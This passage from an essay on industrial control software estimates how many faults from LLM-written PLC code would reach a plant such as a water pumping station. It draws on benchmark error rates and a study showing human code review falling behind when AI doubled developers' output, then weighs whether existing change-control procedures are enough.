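Vogel-Heuser and Ocker (2022), academic researchers with no product to promote, surveyed 68 companies for *Maintainability and evolvability of control software in machine and plant manufacturing*. Their 52-question form covered, among other things, how the companies update software modules. They note that production systems can last 30 to 50 years, while the products made on them change ever more often. A plant of that age may have code from several generations of engineers, and the people who could explain the oldest parts may have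 retired.

### How many faults would reach the plant

The CycleBench results give a rough idea of what reviewers would face. When Chen and colleagues asked eight models directly for programs, 84.93% compiled and 74.63% behaved correctly, so about 12 of every 100 programs that compiled were wrong.

Suppose a water company makes 100 changes a year with model-written code that compiles, and the same error rate applies. The number of faulty changes that reach its stations is then:

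```
faults installed = changes × 0.121 × (1 − catch rate)
```

The catch rate is the share of faulty programs that review and testing stop before the download. The 50% and 90% rates in the table are assumptions.

| Changes per year | Faulty before review | Installed if checks catch 50% | Installed if checks catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.1 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

If the number of changes doubles and the catch rate stays the same, the number of installed faults also doubles. To keep it at 1.2 a year, the company would have to catch 95% of faults instead of 90%.

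The catch rate could easily fall instead. If the team has four hours a month for review, it can spend 29 minutes on each change when there are 100 a year, but only 14 minutes when there are 200. If hurried reviewers caught 80% of faults rather than 90%, the company would install 4.9 faults a year, four times as many as before.

These results depend heavily on the length of the changes. At CycleBench's error rates, 100 changes of up to 20 lines would contain about four faults rather than 12, and 100 changes of over 80 lines would contain about 33. The alternation rule would count as a short change if it stood alone, but it has to work inside an existing program, which CycleBench didn't test.

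More elaborate ways of generating code don't necessarily reduce reviewers' work. CycleGen passed more tasks, but 12.2% of its compiled programs were still wrong, about the same share as with direct requests. For the adapted version of LLM4PLC, which repairs compilation errors, the share was 17.8%. With such a method, reviewers would see more programs that compile, and a larger share of those would be faulty.

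The calculation doesn't show that models are worse than engineers, because Chen and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, and engineers' first drafts also contain mistakes. At any given error rate, such as 3%, doubling the number of changes would double the number of faults installed if the checks stayed as good as before.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed what happened to review when AI raised output among 802 developers at a company that sells online customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go into the product.

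The company reached that level in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI-written changes reached the product about as often as other changes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

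The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, both before and after. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, so nearly all the extra work went into approvals without comments. That looks like a limit on how much careful reading people can do.

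The pumping station calculation can also account for the fall in coverage. Suppose people catch 90% of the faults in the changes they review, and nothing else catches any. With 100 changes and 89% coverage, 2.4 faults would reach the stations. With 200 changes and 68% coverage, 9.4 would. When output doubles and coverage falls this far, the number of installed faults nearly quadruples, even though each review is as good as before.

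Data from public software projects point in a similar direction, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The review rate fell below 30% among heavily automated contributors, which the paper calls "fleet operators". But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the changes showed signs of AI use, so automation can't explain the whole difference.

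He et al. found no sudden drop in quality, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models in a plant. For several reasons, though, that result may not hold there.

A company that runs its product on its own servers can often restore the previous version within minutes. A plant may have to wait for a maintenance window, and restoring the program doesn't undo physical effects, such as water having drained from a tank.

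**Faults in a plant can stay hidden for longer.** Thousands of customers may use a new feature within a day, but the pumping station's cutoff acts only when the normal level control fails, perhaps once in ten years. If a model broke the cutoff, the plant's reversal rate could stay at zero for all that time. As He and colleagues acknowledge, counting reversals misses defects, incidents and later maintenance problems.

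**Plants have older code.** Adopting AI raised output by about 12% in the company's repositories created before 2022, an effect that wasn't statistically significant, and by 44% in newer ones. The company's oldest code dated from 2012, which is recent for a plant whose equipment lasts 30 years. A water company might therefore see a smaller increase in output, which would put less pressure on its reviewers.

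Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new projects. He and colleagues therefore regard their estimate of the gain as an upper bound.

### Does it matter who wrote the change?

One position is that existing change control is sufficient because it applies the same checks to a change regardless of who wrote it. OSHA's five considerations and NIST's sequence of documenting, testing and approving changes apply equally to a program from an engineer, a contractor or a chatbot. Taum Sauk is also evidence for this position. People wrote the code there, and some of them presumably knew the reservoir well, but the plant had no formal procedure for changing its programs. A test simulating water at only one probe would have shown that the emergency stop wouldn't run.

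Plant owners are also used to running code from engineering firms whose programmers may never have visited the site. They rely on specifications and acceptance tests, which should work for model-written code if they work for a contractor's.

The opposing position is that the change control procedure depends on conditions nobody wrote down because they used to be true. Whoever wrote the code understood the plant or could ask someone who did. Writing code took long enough to keep the number of changes small. Reviewers had seen the programmer's earlier work and could keep up with the changes.

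This objection is persuasive where a model differs from a contractor. OSHA requires employers to evaluate the safety record of contractors who do certain work on or near a hazardous process, tell them about the hazards and make sure they train their own staff. A model has no comparable safety record, and its vendor can replace it with a new version at any time. A contractor can also notice on a site visit that pump 2 is smaller than pump 1, whereas an engineer using a model has to realise beforehand that the difference matters and tell the model about it.

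The first position is right about the steps in the procedure, which can all stay and keep their purpose when a model writes the code. The second is right about the people who carry out those steps. Existing change control is probably enough for a few short changes a month if an engineer can explain every line and the test includes the failures. It is unlikely to be enough for a company that doubles its changes and still has four hours a month to review them.

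A company can limit changes to the number its reviewers can handle. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. In a plant, a change to the wording on an operator's screen might qualify, but a change to any line of code that controls a pump would not.

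Maintenance windows limit how often a plant can install code, but they don't solve the problem. If the station accepts new programs only twice a year, a model can have 50 changes waiting for each window. The reviewers would then have to check all 50 together before a fixed download date, which would give them a reason to approve the changes quickly.
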